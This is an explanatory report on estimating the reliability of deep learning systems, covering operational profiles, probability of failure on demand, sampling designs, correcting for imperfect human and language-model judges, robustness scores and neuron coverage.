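# Gaps in reliability estimation for deep learning algorithms, and proposed remedies

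## What a reliability estimate contains and what common measurements leave out

Reliability is the probability that a system performs as required, without failure, over a stated number of uses or length of time and under stated conditions. Engineers developed the theory for hardware, whose parts wear out and break at random, and later extended it to software, where every failure comes from a design mistake. The theory is harder still to apply to deep learning algorithms, which are neural networks, layered mathematical functions whose behaviour comes from training on examples. These networks now inspect products, read medical scans, steer vehicles and answer customers' questions. Developers usually judge such a network by its accuracy on a test set, its tolerance of disturbed inputs or the confidence attached to its answers. These measures are relevant to reliability, but none alone gives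 the probability of failure in use.

The international standard definition, in the International Electrotechnical Commission's Electropedia entry *reliability* (2015), is close to the one above. It adds that the unit of time should suit the item (calendar time, operating cycles, distance run) and that anyone quoting a figure should state the unit clearly. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) suggest counting the number of times a system calls an algorithm, but they prefer miles driven for a self-driving car.

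### The parts of the estimate

Suppose a factory makes steel brackets. A camera photographs each bracket on the belt, a neural network labels the photograph "good" or "defective", and a gate diverts the defective ones. Each photograph is a demand, an occasion on which the system has to do its job. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands and conditions that the system meets in actual use, including how often brackets are clean or oily and how they are lit. A failure is a demand on which the system does not deliver the required service, which here means sending a bracket the wrong way. To count failures, the factory also needs an oracle, a procedure for deciding whether an output was a failure, such as having an inspector re-examine some of the brackets under a microscope. If the network labels a cracked bracket "good" and the inspector overlooks the crack, the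 factory records a failure as a success.

A fault is the defect that causes a failure. If the training photographs included no hairline cracks, the network may never have learned to respond to them, and that fault can stay dormant for months until a cracked bracket arrives. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes a chain in which an activated fault produces an error inside the system, the error propagates into a failure, and the failure of one component can cause a fault in another.

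Failures of a deep learning network can be described with probabilities even though a network with fixed settings normally gives the same photograph the same label every time. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, answered a long-standing objection of this kind about ordinary programs. A program that fails once on an input will always fail on it, but nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive or which of the untried ones would cause a failure. That uncertainty calls for probabilities just as uncertainty about when a worn bearing will fail does.

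The quantity that joins these parts is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn from the operational profile. For a system whose response to each demand is fixed, the formula is

PFD = Σ P(x) · F(x)

where the sum runs over all possible demands x, P(x) is the probability of demand x in the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the oracle judges the response to x a failure and 0 if it does not. For image classifiers, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, call the same quantity the probability of misclassification per input. They write it as an integral, because they treat the space of possible images as continuous.

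For the brackets, we assume for now that all photographs fall into five kinds and that the network treats all photographs of the same kind alike. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of bracket | Share of demands, P(x) | Network's label | F(x) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and clean | 0.950 | good | 0 | 0 |
| Sound, with a film of oil | 0.005 | defective | 1 | 0.005 |
| Dented | 0.030 | defective | 0 | 0 |
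| Missing a bolt hole | 0.013 | defective | 0 | 0 |
| Hairline crack | 0.002 | good | 1 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.007, or seven failures per thousand brackets. If successive brackets are independent draws from the same profile and nobody alters the network, the chance of no failures in n brackets is (1 − PFD)ⁿ. For a hundred brackets, this is about one half.

A second plant might install the same network but wash its brackets less thoroughly, so that oily ones make up 4.5% of the total and clean ones 91%. The probability of failure on demand would then rise to 0.047, and the chance of a hundred brackets without a failure would drop below 1%. A reliability figure for the network therefore has no definite meaning unless the plant is specified. Zhao (2026) makes the same point about the models behind chatbots in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, a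 research agenda for assessing them.

The figure also depends on what counts as a failure. Throwing away a sound bracket wastes a little money, while shipping a cracked one may injure somebody. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, focuses on dangerous failures. For the first plant, 0.007 is correct if both errors count as failures, and 0.002 is correct if only cracked brackets sent to customers count.

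In practice, the factory has to estimate the shares and failures in the table from samples, so a usable claim also needs a statement of uncertainty, such as an upper bound with a confidence level. It needs an expiry condition too, because a new camera, a retrained network or a different steel supplier can make the old evidence irrelevant.

### Faults against failures

A low fault count does not establish that a system is reliable, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. The best-known evidence comes from Ed Adams's 1984 analysis of failure reports for nine widely used IBM software products. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) sorted Adams's data into eight classes by the average time a fault takes to cause a failure. Faults in the rarest class, which cause a failure once in 5,000 years of use, made up 33.4% of the total. The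 proportions were similar across the products.

The two rarest classes of fault together accounted for 61.6% of the fixes IBM's programmers made but 2.9% of the failures a typical user would see. The two most frequent classes made up 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures. In Zhao's example, removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure once every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much.

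A program can thus contain many faults and still run well. In *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, Littlewood (2005) estimated that Windows XP had over a million faults, based on the usual density in commercial code. Yet the average time between Windows failures had risen from about 300 hours in late-1990s versions to about 3,000. Repairs can also cause failures. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most of the failures he studied to changes programmers had made while trying to fix something else.

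Adams studied conventional software, and his percentages may not hold for neural networks, but the same arithmetic applies. In the bracket example, an engineer who uses training to fix twenty obscure weaknesses but not the oil film problem will greatly shorten the list of known problems but barely reduce the number of misdirected brackets.

### Two purposes of testing

People test software either to find and remove faults or to support a claim about how it will behave in future use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call these debug testing and operational testing. Zhao calls the second acceptance testing and compares the two to driving lessons and the driving test, since an instructor makes the learner repeat whatever goes badly, while an examiner follows a set protocol to find out how the candidate drives.

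Fault-finding and acceptance testing call for different test inputs. A team looking for faults in the bracket classifier would sensibly photograph 100 brackets of each of the five kinds. It would see 200 wrong labels out of 500 and learn at once about the oil and the cracks. But the 40% failure rate would be useless as a forecast, since the plant's real rate is 0.7%. For acceptance testing, the team would draw 500 brackets as they come off the belt, which would probably include two or three oily ones and perhaps one cracked one, or none. Engineers would learn less about what to fix from this sample, but they could better predict how often the classifier will fail in the plant.

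Data from a fault hunt can still be used to estimate reliability if someone corrects for how the team chose the cases. Multiplying the failure proportion for each kind of bracket by that kind's share on the belt gives the right answer, 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.007. But this correction requires knowing the shares, and therefore the operational profile, and it cannot account for a kind of bracket that the team never photographed.

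Researchers also disagree about which kind of testing improves a product more. Cobb and Mills estimated that testing according to expected use was about 20 times as cost-effective at finding failures as coverage testing, in which the tester tries to exercise every path through the program. Their calculation assumes that coverage testing is as likely to hit a rare fault as a frequent one. Frankl and colleagues modelled the question mathematically and found that neither approach is always better. Debug testing does better when testers guess well where the faults are, and it can do worse when it mostly finds trivial ones. They concluded more firmly that debug testing, however many faults it removes, gives no defensible estimate of the resulting reliability.

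Public benchmarks for language models mostly resemble tests meant to find faults. Benchmark designers pick difficult tasks to separate strong models from weak ones. Zhao accepts benchmarks as evidence of reliability only when their tasks can be connected to a particular population of users and a stated criterion of failure.

### Why neural networks are harder to assess

Frankl and colleagues define failure using a specification, a complete set of permitted pairs of input and output. A program fails on an input when its output is not one of those permitted for that input. The bracket classifier has no such specification because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a defective bracket, which is much of the reason for training a network. Engineers have only a finite set of photographs that people have labelled, some of them wrongly.

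Weak specifications are an old problem. For office software, whose manuals are often vague, Littlewood and Strigini proposed defining failure by the system's effect on its user. A word processor that corrupts a file has failed, regardless of its manual. The same definition works for the factory, where anyone would count a cracked bracket that reaches a customer as a failure. It requires more of the oracle, though, because someone has to discover that the bracket was cracked.

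A second difficulty comes from how neural networks learn. When a conventional program fails, a programmer can look for the responsible lines and change them. Even then, as Frankl and colleagues point out, "the fault" is not well defined, because people identify it by the repair they made, and another team might have repaired something else. A neural network's behavior depends on many numerical weights that training sets jointly, so there are no responsible lines to change. The usual remedy is to retrain with more examples, which may also change the network's answers to inputs unrelated to the original failure.

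Training also makes the "stated conditions" in the definition of reliability harder to specify. Hong and colleagues count a network's training data as part of its operating environment, so an object absent from the data lies outside the conditions for which the system was built. It is much harder to write into a contract how closely new brackets must resemble the training photographs than to specify a motor's temperature range.

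A network may also give different outputs for inputs that a person would consider equivalent. A programmer can make a calculator ignore spaces, so that "17+25" and "17 + 25" always give the same sum, but a trained classifier has no comparable guarantee. It may give different labels to two photographs of the same bracket that differ only by pixel changes too small for a person to notice. In 2024 experiments that Zhao cites, Sclar and colleagues changed the formatting of prompts without changing their meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open language model that Meta released in 2023, varied by as much as 76 percentage points.

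The ones and zeros in the bracket table's F(x) column are therefore too simple. If the network misses a hairline crack in seven photographs out of ten, depending on tiny differences in angle and reflection, the crack contributes 0.002 × 0.7, or 0.0014, to the total. A tester who photographed one cracked bracket once would have recorded either 0.002 or 0.

### What the existing methods supply

Of the common measurements, accuracy on held-out data (labelled examples kept back from training) is the closest to a reliability estimate. Zhao and colleagues note that the error rate on such a set is the standard statistical estimate of the probability of misclassification if the set is a random sample from the operational profile. That condition often fails because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples for every category, while the categories of bracket on the belt are not equally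 common.

Robustness is the degree to which outputs stay correct when inputs are disturbed or conditions shift. Many tests of it check only that the output stays the same. Zhao and colleagues point out that a classifier that answers "dogs" to every picture is perfectly robust in that sense, but worthless. Robustness counts towards reliability only when measured against the true label. Zhao and colleagues measure it this way within small cells of the input space and weight each cell by how often inputs fall in it during use.

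Unlike testing, formal verification can prove that no disturbance below a set size will change a given label. There is no formula for how much such a proof should raise an estimate of reliability, though the question is old. Littlewood and Strigini describe an exceptionally large computer-aided analysis of the safety software for the Sizewell nuclear reactor in Britain. The analysis found some problems, none reported to affect safety, but parts of the program were too complex for the tool to analyse. Experts had to judge the value of the analysis informally.

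Records of failures in the field have the advantage of coming from real use, but in 2021 Hong and colleagues found few available for autonomous systems, because companies regard the data as sensitive. California's published road-test reports were a notable exception. They also found no universal metric for an algorithm's reliability, and researchers had been using prediction accuracy, robustness measures and confidence scores instead. The table shows how these methods and test coverage relate to the parts of the estimate.

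| Method family | What it returns | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | The share of stored, labelled examples that the model gets right | Whether the examples match the operational profile; errors in the labels; how long the figure stays valid |
| Robustness tests | The size of disturbance that changes an output, or the share of disturbed inputs on which the output holds | How often each input and each disturbance occurs in use; often, whether the undisturbed output was correct |
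| Formal verification | A proof that no disturbance within a set limit changes the output, or a counterexample | The frequency of demands inside and outside the proved regions; whether the proved output is the right one |
| Test coverage | The share of program paths, network units or listed situations that the tests exercised | The probability of failure itself, since exercising a part gives neither its frequency of use nor its failure rate |
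| Confidence scores | A number for each output that expresses how likely the model rates it to be right | Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right; the mix of demands in use |
| Field failure records | Counts of reported failures, sometimes with the miles, hours or uses behind them | Failures that nobody noticed or reported; the number of uses, where nobody logged it; whether the counts apply to the next version |

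## Test inputs and failure judgements that do not match real use

Users of the same language model can ask it different kinds of questions, and its accuracy can vary widely between them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports GPT-4o's accuracy on two sets of reading questions. The model got 90.9% right on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55.2% on RACE-H, which asks multiple-choice questions at high-school level.

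Imagine an office where 80% of requests resemble BoolQ and 20% resemble RACE-H, and a school with the opposite proportions. If the scores hold for each kind of request, the expected success rates are weighted averages:

Office: 0.8 × 0.909 + 0.2 × 0.552 = 0.838

School: 0.2 × 0.909 + 0.8 × 0.552 = 0.623

The office would see 16 failures per hundred requests and the school 38. If requests are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 17% for the office and under 1% for the school. A test with equal numbers of both question types would give a success rate of 73%, which is too low for the office and too high for the school.

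The mix matters less for a model whose scores on the two tests are closer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored 90.0% and 84.0% on the same tests, which gives 88.8% for the office and 85.2% for the school. Which model is better can also depend on the mix. GPT-4o leads by 0.9 points on BoolQ-style questions alone, but Sonnet 4.5 overtakes it once RACE-H-style questions exceed about 3% of the total.

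### HIP-LLM and ranges of prior belief

These averages treat each test score as exact. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues built a statistical model called HIP-LLM (for "hierarchical imprecise probability") that carries the uncertainty in the scores through to the final figure. It divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. The calculation then works upwards:

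p(domain) = Σ Ω · θ

p(overall) = Σ W · p(domain)

R(n) = p(overall)ⁿ

Here θ is the probability of success on a task from one subdomain, Ω is that subdomain's share of its domain's tasks, and W is the domain's share of all tasks. R(n) is the probability of n successes in a row. Together, Ω and W describe the operational profile.

HIP-LLM is a Bayesian method, so it starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believed before testing, and updates it with the results. The subdomains of a domain share a prior with two settings. One is μ, the success rate that the assessor expects, and the other is ν, the number of past observations that this expectation is worth. For fixed μ and ν, the estimate of θ after C successes in N tests is

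(C + μν) / (N + ν)

The full model also estimates μ and ν from results across the domain, so having many results on basic Python can make an estimate for data science more stable when there are few data science results. It treats separate domains as independent, so failures at coding do not change the estimate for reasoning.

Assessors seldom have grounds for one exact prior, so HIP-LLM accepts a range of settings and reports the lowest and highest results. A single prior would hide how much an early estimate depends on the assessor's opinion. Suppose an assessor expects a success rate between 80% and 90% and gives that belief the weight of 30 to 100 observations. If the model then passes 6 of 10 tests, the estimated success rate ranges from 75% to 87%. After 600 passes in 1,000 tests, it ranges from 61% to 63%.

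The researchers' simulations show the same effect. With a true success rate of 58.6% and 1,900 test results, the choice of prior moved HIP-LLM's central estimate by up to 0.8 percentage points. With 19,000 results, it moved the estimate by about 0.1 points, giving estimates from 57.8% to 58.0%. This range missed the true value because it reflects only disagreement about priors, not random variation in the test results. HIP-LLM's wider 90% interval contained the true value.

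HIP-LLM requires an operational profile but does not supply one. Lacking usage data, the researchers set the task shares in proportion to the sizes of the benchmark datasets, so reasoning received 85% of the weight regardless of how people use the models. They also rank GPT-4o second of four models, close behind Sonnet 4.5, but their own test scores and shares give GPT-4o about 68% and the other three 80% or 81%. The comparison of task mixes does not depend on that ranking.

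### Estimating the operational profile

A team can estimate the shares from records of use, but it first has to decide which kinds of demand to distinguish. Zhao recommends choosing kinds that matter for the claim and that the available evidence can support. For a customer-support chatbot, each kind might combine a type of billing problem, a language and the customer's circumstances. The team then sorts a random sample of past conversations into these kinds and counts how many fall into each. If 240 of 1,000 conversations concern refunds, the estimated share is 24%, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 27%.

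Rare but serious demands may not appear in such a sample. The team can search the records for them and test the system on what it finds, but it should not count these cases as if they had turned up at random. For small groups of users, Zhao suggests using data from larger groups to help estimate reliability, as HIP-LLM does between subdomains. Where the records do not support an exact share for each type of request, the team can use a range. For example, if RACE-H-style questions make up between 20% and 35% of someone's requests, GPT-4o's expected success rate lies between 78.4% and 83.8%.

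Usage records can be incomplete, because privacy rules limit what a company can keep and feedback comes only from users who choose to give it. A new product has no records. For such cases, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, suggest realistic simulation and artificially varied data. They also propose using the profile to look for faults near the inputs that users send most often. Their paper is a research plan and reports no experiments.

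Zhao proposes judging a profile by its predictions, since a good one should help forecast failures in the following months. The profile also needs a date, because use changes over time.

### Choosing which inputs to label

A team with plenty of records may still be able to label only a few of them. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) give the example of a hospital that wants to test a network on its own patients' MRI scans, where finding the correct label may take a biopsy. They looked for ways to estimate accuracy from a small number of well-chosen labelled examples.

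One option is stratified sampling. The team divides the stored inputs into groups called strata, labels some inputs from each, and weights each stratum's failure rate by its share of use:

Estimated PFD = Σ P(stratum) × (failures found in the stratum / inputs labelled in the stratum)

Li and colleagues divided the inputs into strata by the network's confidence. They gave 20% of the labels to the most confident 80% of inputs, 40% to the next 10%, and 40% to the least confident 10%. With 500 labels, the bracket factory might get the following results (the counts are invented).

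| Network's confidence | Share of brackets | Labelled | Failures | Contribution to PFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.80 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 200 | 4 | 0.002 |
| Low | 0.10 | 200 | 10 | 0.005 |

The estimate is 0.7%, while the uncorrected proportion, 14 failures in 500, would have been 2.8%.

The stratified design works well when the network's confidence is trustworthy. For three networks that read handwritten digits, Li and colleagues found that its estimates had 20% to 38% of the variance of simple random sampling. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the design needed only that fraction of the labels for the same precision. But when the researchers trained networks on data with some digits' labels swapped, the variance rose to three to four times that of random sampling.

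The bracket table, for example, relies on 100 labels for 80% of the brackets. If the network confidently mislabelled 1% of those brackets, the true overall failure rate would be 1.5%, but there would still be a 37% chance of finding no failures among the 100.

Li and colleagues preferred a method that uses the network's last hidden layer, the stage just before the answer, rather than its confidence. The method picks a sample whose pattern of activity in that layer resembles the pattern across all stored inputs. In 20 experiments with digits, driving images and everyday photographs, the variance was 38% to 71% of the variance under random sampling. On average, the method needed about half as many labels.

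A random sample from a good network gives engineers few failures to study. They can instead test failure-prone inputs more often than they occur and reweight the results, as in the bracket fault hunt. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and the general formula is

Estimated PFD = (1/n) Σ [P(x) / Q(x)] · F(x)

where the sum runs over the n tested inputs, P(x) and F(x) have the same meaning as before, and Q(x) is the input's probability of selection for the test. Suppose the factory knows that 0.5% of its brackets are oily and 0.2% cracked, and it makes each kind 30% of a test of 500. All 150 oily brackets fail, and each counts as 0.005/0.30, or one sixtieth of a failure. All 150 cracked brackets fail too, and each counts as 0.002/0.30, or one 150th. The weighted total is 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 failures in 500, or 0.7%. The engineers now have 300 failures to study as well as the right estimate.

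*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) introduces DeepEST, a method of this type for cases where nobody knows in advance which kinds of input cause trouble. It selects about 80% of inputs using clues, such as low confidence or network activity unlike that seen in training, and the rest at random. It calculates each input's chance of selection and divides by that chance when estimating the failure rate.

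With 200 labels for each of five networks, the version of DeepEST that used confidence found between 2 and 24 times as many failures as random sampling. The gain was largest for the most accurate networks. For one of them, it found an average of 65 of the 132 digits the network misclassified, while random sampling found about three.

Finding more failures did not always give a better estimate. On one network, the confidence version found nearly seven times as many failures as random sampling, but its mean squared error was seven times as large. A version that combined confidence with distance from the training data found fewer failures. It estimated accuracy more precisely than random sampling for three of the networks and less precisely for two.

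Reweighting cannot correct for parts of the operational profile that the test leaves out. Suppose the factory starts making painted brackets, which make up 1% of production, and the network mislabels every one. If the test includes no painted brackets, it records none of these failures, and the formula still gives 0.7%, although the true rate is 1.7%. DeepEST's random selections give every stored photograph some chance of being tested, but they cannot include kinds of input missing from the stored set.

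If the factory knows how many painted brackets it makes, it can count them all as failures, which gives an upper figure of 1.7%. But no calculation on the test results will reveal painted brackets that the factory does not know exist. When the test includes a kind of input but very rarely selects it, a single failure may carry a weight of several hundred and dominate the total, so Zhao advises checking for extreme weights.

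### Correcting for an imperfect judge

The calculations so far assume that the oracle is always right. Zhao cites a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues in which people checking language models' answers missed some errors, particularly on difficult questions. Many companies now use a second language model as the judge. Such judges can favour an answer because of its position or length, or because they wrote it themselves. Comparing several judges is only a partial safeguard, since they may share a bias. Human raters' preferences may also differ from those of the people who will use the service.

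When failures are rare, small judging errors can greatly distort the estimated failure rate. Suppose a system fails on 1% of demands, and the judge misses 10% of failures and flags 2% of good outputs as failures. Of 10,000 demands, 100 are failures, and the judge catches 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 good outputs, so more than two thirds of the 288 flagged outputs are good. The apparent failure rate is 2.88%, almost three times the true rate.

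If the assessor knows the judge's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true figure:

True rate = (apparent rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to accuracy scores from model judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for failure rates used here. The error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of outputs with trusted labels (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026). The detection rate is the share of the set's true failures that the judge flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its good outputs that the judge flagged.

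Wrong labels in a stored test set also distort reliability estimates. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to fail on 1% of inputs. Auditing a random sample of labels can give the error rates needed to correct the estimate, provided the auditors are more reliable than the people who labelled the set.

When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to the judge's false-alarm rate. If that rate is really 2.5%, an apparent failure rate of 2.88% implies a true failure rate of 0.43%, but if it is 3%, the formula returns a negative number.

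### How accurate model judges are

Published calibration sets are often too small to establish low failure rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (96.8%). Its false-alarm rate was therefore 3.2%, but with only three errors in 94 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Such a judge may be adequate for measuring something common, but its false-alarm rate is far too uncertain to establish a failure rate near 1%.

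The same study applied these error rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human-written reviews, although the calibration set contained no such pairs. It describes the assumption that the rates still hold for them as plausible but untested. Other work gives reason to worry that error rates may not transfer in this way.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well two model judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded two smaller models' answers on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. It used Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. J ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 in mathematics and from 0.09 to 0.53 in biology, where both judges did much worse on answers from Gemma 3 12B than on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B.

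The correction formula divides by J, so a low J magnifies every calibration error, by more than tenfold when J is 0.09. Calibrating the judge on one model's answers and reusing the result for another model can also mislead. In one of Fiedler's biology comparisons, a shared calibration led to a confident conclusion that the more accurate model was the less accurate one. In some of the simulations, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one.

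Fiedler recommends collecting human labels for each model until the judge's J is stable across them. A different estimator, PPI++, also works better with weak judges. It takes the success rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it based on how far the judge's average verdict on the unlabelled outputs differs from its average on the labelled ones. With a poor judge, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate depends mostly on the human labels.

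No correction works if the checking procedure flags nothing. The apparent failure rate, detection rate and false alarm rate are then all zero, so the correction formula becomes zero divided by zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's ordering agent, a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human review of 100 conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, while the automatic gate that passes or fails each conversation flagged none. In a smaller batch, the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems.

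The main problem was the scoring form and the gate rather than the judge model. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described trouble with confirming an order or with the contents of the cart. But the scoring form covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use the scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

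In one of the test conversations, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge has to check the allergy against the cart to decide whether the agent then behaved safely, but the form had no category for safety. The study covers a single product, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. It does show that calibration should cover the whole path from the system's output to the recorded verdict, because testing the judge model alone would have missed the disconnected gate.

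### Failures of different severity

A plain failure count gives an awkward sentence the same weight as wrong billing advice. Zhao proposes grading failures by severity and stating which grades a reliability claim covers. In Zhao's invented example, a company will accept a billing chatbot only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a failure of grade 3 or worse. Such failures include materially incorrect advice, disclosure of private account details and false reports that a problem has been solved. An estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9% would not meet this requirement, because the upper bound is above 2.5%.

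Another approach is to give each failure a cost and estimate the average cost. If throwing away a sound bracket costs $1 and shipping a cracked one costs $500, the first plant's seven failures per thousand brackets cost $1,005. Fixing the oil problem would remove five of the seven failures but only $5 of the cost. People may dispute these costs, especially where injuries are involved, so it is safer to report the grades separately as well.

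Judges may also be better at spotting one grade of failure than another. Zhang and colleagues rated the automatic checks as moderately good at catching invented statistics and replies in the wrong language, poor at catching phantom items in the cart, and very poor at catching orders placed without proper confirmation. Applying one average detection rate to every grade would undercount the failures that cost customers money. Each grade needs its own calibration, which is hard because serious failures are usually the rarest.

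### Right answers from irrelevant features

An oracle that checks only the final answer will also count an answer as correct when the network reached it for a bad reason. Suppose all the cracked brackets in the training photographs carry one supplier's stamp. The network may learn to respond to the stamp instead of the cracks. It will then label that supplier's cracked brackets correctly but label cracked brackets from other suppliers as good.

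In the University of Waterloo thesis *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Applications*, Tian proposed a property called object relevance to address this problem. An image classifier has this property if its answers depend on features of the target object rather than irrelevant ones such as the background. Tian tested for it with metamorphic testing, which changes an input and checks whether the new output relates to the old one as it should. The method therefore does not need a label for the image.

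Tian's two tests had average precision of 64.1% and 96.4%, meaning that those shares of the classifications they flagged did rest on irrelevant features. Tian found that such classifications were common in practice and that existing training strategies did not effectively prevent them. The precision figures show how far an engineer can trust a flag, but they do not measure how many cases a test missed, so they are not enough to estimate how common the problem is.

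When the network uses the supplier's stamp to label a bracket correctly, the result still counts as a success under the factory's current operational profile, so it does not change the probability of failure on demand. Relying on the stamp becomes a problem when the factory changes suppliers or another plant adopts the network. The bracket table treats all cracked brackets as one kind of demand. If a test shows that the network relies on the stamp, the engineers should split that row into cracked brackets with and without the stamp, and sample both.

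## Robustness scores and test coverage as evidence of reliability

Even if a factory samples its brackets carefully, its test set contains only a small fraction of the photographs its camera could take. Researchers commonly use two methods to learn about the inputs a test set leaves out. In robustness testing, they alter known inputs slightly and check whether the network's outputs stay the same. In coverage testing, they measure how much of the network the test inputs activate. Both methods produce percentages that are easy to mistake for reliability figures.

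### What robustness tests measure

Much robustness research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network answers wrongly. The researcher first limits the size of the alteration. For example, if an image's pixel values run from 0 to 255, each value might be allowed to change by up to 16.

An attack success rate is the share of inputs for which an attack algorithm finds a harmful disturbance within the limit. One common algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates which small pixel changes would push the network towards a wrong answer, makes them, and repeats the calculation from the new image. Other researchers report the size of the smallest harmful disturbance. An attack can only give an upper bound on that size, because a better attack may find a smaller disturbance. A certified radius gives a lower bound, because a mathematical proof shows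 that no disturbance up to that size changes the label. If a proof covers changes of up to 2 levels and an attack succeeds with 6, the smallest harmful disturbance is larger than 2 levels and no larger than 6.

Accuracy under common corruptions is closer to ordinary use. The tester applies a fixed list of effects, such as blur, noise and fog, and counts the correct answers. But the tester chooses the list and the strength of each effect. If a classifier gets 98% of blurred images right and 60% of foggy ones, an equal average gives 79%. Images from an indoor camera above a vibrating conveyor would have blur but no fog, so 79% would greatly underestimate the classifier's accuracy there.

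Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* how much the choice of disturbance matters. Among other networks, they tested ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct when each pixel's value could change by up to 16 levels.

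| Source of the disturbance | Images that stayed correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 97.2% |
| Gaussian (bell-curve) random noise | 95.3% |
| Random noise from a distribution that an algorithm shaped to cause errors | 76.3% |
| PGD attack, three steps | 3.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 0.0% |

Increasing PGD from three steps to ten reduced the share of images that survived from 3.1% to 0.05%. With a limit of 4 levels, 34.9% of the images survived ten steps. The choice of test can also change which network looks better. ResNet18 beat the larger ResNet50 by 97.2% to 94.9% under uniform noise, but ResNet50 led by 86.8% to 76.3% under the specially shaped noise.

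These percentages exclude images that the network misclassified even without perturbation. ResNet18's accuracy on unperturbed images was 87.7%, so with a robustness score of 97.2% under uniform noise, it would label about 0.877 × 0.972, or 85%, of all images correctly and fail on the other 15%.

None of the scores accounts for how often the disturbances occur in use. An attack might find a harmful pattern of pixels for every photograph in the bracket factory, but if the camera never produces those patterns, they add nothing to the probability of failure on demand. Zhao and colleagues therefore planned to search for faults near the inputs that users send most often. Even a fault on a realistic image may add little to that probability, because a realistic image can still be very rare.

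Zhao's plan excludes deliberate attackers because their behaviour is hard to describe with a probability distribution. An attacker who finds a harmful input can send it as often as they like. Attack success rates are useful evidence about security, which Zhao argues separately from reliability.

### Neuron coverage

People who test ordinary software often record which lines of code their tests have run, since a test cannot expose a mistake in a line that it never reaches. For neural networks this record is almost useless, because nearly every input runs all the code. In the experiments of *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced neuron coverage as an alternative, ten random inputs ran 100% of each network's code but activated at most 34% of its neurons, the small computing units that make up the network. The new measure is

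Neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test input pushes above a threshold / all neurons

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as activated. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which coverage falls from 67% to 17% when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75. Other researchers have proposed finer criteria. Some divide each neuron's range of activity into sections and count the sections that the tests reach, while others count neurons whose activity goes outside the range seen in training.

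Early studies reported that test sets with high coverage found many faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the adversarial search used to create the test inputs probably found those faults whether or not it raised coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether neuron coverage helps to find faults by checking whether test sets with higher coverage contained more successful attacks. They added a reward for activating more neurons to two attack algorithms and generated 2,095 test sets, with over 200,000 images, for eight networks that read digits, classified photographs or steered a car. Only 2 of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

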